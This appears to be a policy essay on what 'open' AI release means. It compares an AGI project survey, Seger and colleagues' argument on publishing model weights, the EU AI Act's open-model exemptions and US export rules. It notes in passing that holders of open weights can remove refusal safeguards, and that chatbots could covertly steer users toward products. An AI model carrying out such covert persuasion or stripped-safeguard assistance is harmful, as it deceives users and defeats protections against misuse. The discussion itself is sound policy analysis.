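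Publishing tools might even concentrate power, as Smith and colleagues argued. In *The Tech Oligopoly* (Diplomatic Courier, 2019), Arif Khan, SingularityNET's marketing chief, argues that large companies publish code but keep control of its development by deciding which outside suggestions to accept. His example is Theano, a deep-learning library from Yoshua Bengio's university laboratory. He says the laboratory gave it up because it couldn't match the tutorials, interfaces and hardware support that much richer companies offered. Khan was promoting a competing approach, and one library is not much evidence. But the example does show a limit to Goertzel's point about copying code. Although anyone may copy a company's framework and take it in a new direction, few can afford to keep up with the original.

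Bostrom argues that if companies published all their code, computing power would matter more, and those who already have money and political power can get more of it. Open code might therefore prevent one laboratory from controlling AGI but still leave most people with very little influence.

Some of the hoped-for benefits of openness depend on information rather than code. In an article for a petition, Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues asked developers to be open about what AI is used for as well as how it works. They worried that chatbots could slip persuasive messages into ordinary conversation, and thought people could resist if they knew. A published harness could reveal an instruction to recommend a certain product, but not that the developer had trained the model to prefer it, because that preference would be in the weights.

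### Can anyone, anywhere, take part?

Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 33 open projects in their survey. They said that so many present a policy challenge because their code makes AGI research accessible to anyone in the world. This would matter most for attempts to regulate AGI country by country, because if one government banned a project, people elsewhere could download its code and continue. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a proposed international treaty that would keep dangerous work from moving to countries without rules.

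Their conclusion is reasonable for a project such as Soar, whose architecture anyone can download and develop further. It is much weaker for a company that publishes a training environment or a kit for connecting to its servers. People in every country can read this code, but they can't use it to continue the company's work.

The survey also assumed that AGI might need only "modest computing resources" and so could be developed wherever there was enough research talent. If that is true, a small amount of well-chosen code could spread AGI research widely. If AGI instead needs a training run like those for today's leading models, a ban in the few countries with enough chips could still work after the code was public.

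The survey also recommends that policymakers consider focusing on the largest projects. Openness labels are least reliable for these projects, so a government would do better to ask what each one has released.

Support for openness is also a poor guide to what a project publishes. Fitzgerald and colleagues name three projects that argued for democratising code so that anyone could do AGI research. MARAGI and SingularityNET published code, but DeepBrainz had none online.

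### Sharing the benefits without the weights

The debate changed when model weights became the most valuable thing a developer could release. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) use "open-source" to mean that anyone can get a model's architecture and weights. They argue that open release had so far done much more good than harm, but that some models in the near future would be too dangerous to release this way, at least at first.

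Seger and colleagues' argument depends on what people can do with a model's weights. A developer may train a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon. Someone who has the weights can remove this safeguard, or fine-tune the model to make it better at the forbidden task. The developer can't take the weights back or make anyone install a corrected version. With ordinary software, publishing a flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can fix it. Seger and colleagues think this advantage may disappear for very capable models, whose flaws are slow to find and difficult to repair.

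None of this applies directly to a company that publishes a harness and keeps its model's weights private. The company can still change its safeguards, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. But outsiders could use the harness with somebody else's open weights, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that better software can sometimes let a model do much more. A harness that is harmless with today's open models might be dangerous with a stronger one released a year later.

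Seger and colleagues allow for this by calling for detailed standards on when to release components, based on the risks of different combinations. They also want developers to assess what a model could do after someone has modified it. For a harness, this would mean testing it with the strongest open-weight models as well as the developer's own, and repeating the tests when better models appear.

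They also propose other ways to get the benefits of open release. The next table pairs the three benefits they discuss with alternatives they recommend and shows what would be lost.

| Benefit | Alternative | What outsiders would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of models | Special access for researchers and auditors | The freedom to test without the developer's permission |
| Faster progress on useful applications | Access arranged for particular research and products | A copy that keeps working if access ends |
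| Less concentrated control | Democratic oversight of development decisions | The ability to build a rival system |

The first alternative seems the most promising, because an auditor with deep access to a closed model could learn more about its dangers than a member of the public could from a harness and a client library. Bostrom similarly favours partial openness that lets outsiders work on a project's safety and supervise its plans. A company that the survey rule classifies as closed could be easier to hold to account than one it classifies as open.

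The control that open-sourcing gives outsiders is harder to replace. Goertzel wants people outside the large companies to be able to build AGI themselves, and a seat on an oversight board doesn't let them do that. Seger and colleagues accept that their alternatives have shortcomings. Whether this shortcoming is acceptable depends on whether one worries more about a company ignoring its overseers or about a stranger having a dangerous model.

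### When separate releases add up

Outsiders can combine what several companies publish. One developer may release a harness, a second the weights of a strong model, and a third a training recipe. Although each keeps back something essential, the three releases together may supply most of a working system. ByteDance did something similar when it reproduced DeepSeek's reinforcement learning by combining DeepSeek's published method with Alibaba's model. People who argue that partial releases are harmless usually consider one company at a time, so they overlook such combinations.

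A company that considers only its own release can underestimate the effect of that release. Suppose AGI requires five components and other developers have already published four of them. The company that publishes the fifth may see it as a minor tool, even though it completes the set. Somebody would still have to make the components work together, which is often difficult, and have enough computing power to run them.

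Bostrom describes a similar possibility for ideas. Large groups have an enormous advantage if every developer has to discover everything alone. But if most of what they need is public and the winner adds one final insight, a group's chance of winning might be roughly proportional to its size. Suppose that under secrecy the chance rises with the square of the group's size. A team of 10 would then be 10,000 times less likely to win than a team of 1,000, but only 100 times less likely if ideas were shared. There may be many small teams, so one of them could well come first, and Bostrom warns that openness might therefore help a small group take control of the future.

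How worrying this is depends on what AGI turns out to need. One of two possibilities Goertzel considers is that a fairly simple trick would put whoever knew it far ahead of everyone else. He accepts that there would then be a reasonable argument for secrecy, if one trusts the people who hold the secret. A partial release would be very dangerous if it included the trick, even in a few lines of code, and almost harmless otherwise.

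In the other scenario, which he thinks more likely, AGI emerges from many different components. He argues that secrecy would then achieve less, because the work would take years and employees would carry ideas from one company to another. He adds that secrecy would also keep outsiders from improving parts that no company cared about. But partial releases are also most likely to add up in this scenario. No single release would matter very much, so a rule that judged each one separately might approve them all.

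### What counts as open in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, draws its main line for AI models around the weights and the licence. It regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Article 53 gives the providers of these models four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation for regulators.
2. Give information to companies that build on the model.
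3. Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must be free and open-source, and let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Act doesn't require providers to release training code or data, so a model can qualify without meeting the Open Source AI Definition. The summary of training content is still compulsory because, according to the Act's preamble, releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its data.

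The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret the licence condition strictly. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 would probably not get the exemption, because of their limits on selling access. The survey would probably still classify both developers as open.

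The exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for risks from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

operations = 6 × weights used for each token × training tokens

A model that uses 42 billion weights for each token, like Muse Spark Open, would therefore reach the threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens. Its provider would have to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks, even if anyone could download it. The models most likely to matter for AGI are therefore the least likely to qualify for the exemption. This fits Seger and colleagues' view that governments should enforce safety measures on open models when the stakes are high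 enough.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply components for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to make a written agreement with the system's provider. Companies are exempt for tools they publish under a free and open-source licence, but not for general-purpose models. A developer can therefore benefit from opening its tools without changing its duties for a closed model.

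### Published software and US export rules

The US Export Administration Regulations control the transfer of certain goods, software and technology to other countries. They generally don't apply to published software, though there are exceptions, including for some encryption software. Software counts as published, whether or not it is relevant to AGI, when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for instance from an open website.

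Weights that a developer posts for anyone to download can also fall outside export regulations because they are published. If a company keeps its weights private, the regulations can apply when it sends them abroad. Whether it then needs a government licence depends on how the regulations classify the weights, where they are going, who will receive them and what the recipient will use them for.

The US export rules divide projects differently from both the survey and the EU. A project that sent its code to everyone who asked, and let them pass it on, might count as published under the export rules but only as restricted in the survey. If its licence allowed redistribution but banned commercial use, the code could still count as published, but a model released on those terms would fail the EU's test.

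The export rules also fit poorly with Bostrom's fears, because publishing code can remove a legal control just as the code spreads most widely. A company may need permission to send a powerful program to one foreign laboratory, but the regulations may no longer apply if it publishes the same program for everyone. This exemption has a practical basis, since a government can do little to control the export of something that people everywhere can already download.

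### One company under three rules

Suppose a company outside the EU publishes a harness, an evaluation suite and some GPU routines under the Apache 2.0 licence. It keeps its strongest model's weights and training code private and sells API access to the model in Europe. Different things would matter under each of the three rules.

| Rule | What it examines | Tools | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI survey | Whether any downloadable code is relevant to AGI | Make the company open if someone judges the harness relevant | Has no effect if any tool counts |
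| EU exemption for models | Whether the weights are public, under what licence, and whether the model has systemic risk | Have no effect on the model's duties | Not exempt |
| US export rules | Whether each item is published | Generally outside the rules | Weights subject to the rules |

The company could accurately call its harness open source, and a survey could classify the company as open, but it would still have to document its model for EU regulators. It would also have to check the US export rules before sending the weights to a data centre in another country, even though anyone there could download its tools. API customers would receive the model's answers but not its weights, so their access would raise different legal questions, such as whether US sanctions barred the company from serving them.

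Suppose the company also publishes the weights of an older, smaller model under Apache 2.0, with the information that the EU requires. The survey class stays the same. The older model qualifies for the EU exemption if it doesn't have systemic risk, but the company's strongest model still doesn't qualify. Under US export rules, the older weights now count as published, but the newer ones don't.

If the company had instead required large businesses to buy a licence before hosting the older model, it would probably have lost the EU exemption for that model too. The outcome under US rules would be less certain and would depend on whether the licence restricted passing on the weights or only selling access to them. The company would still count as open in the survey because of its harness.
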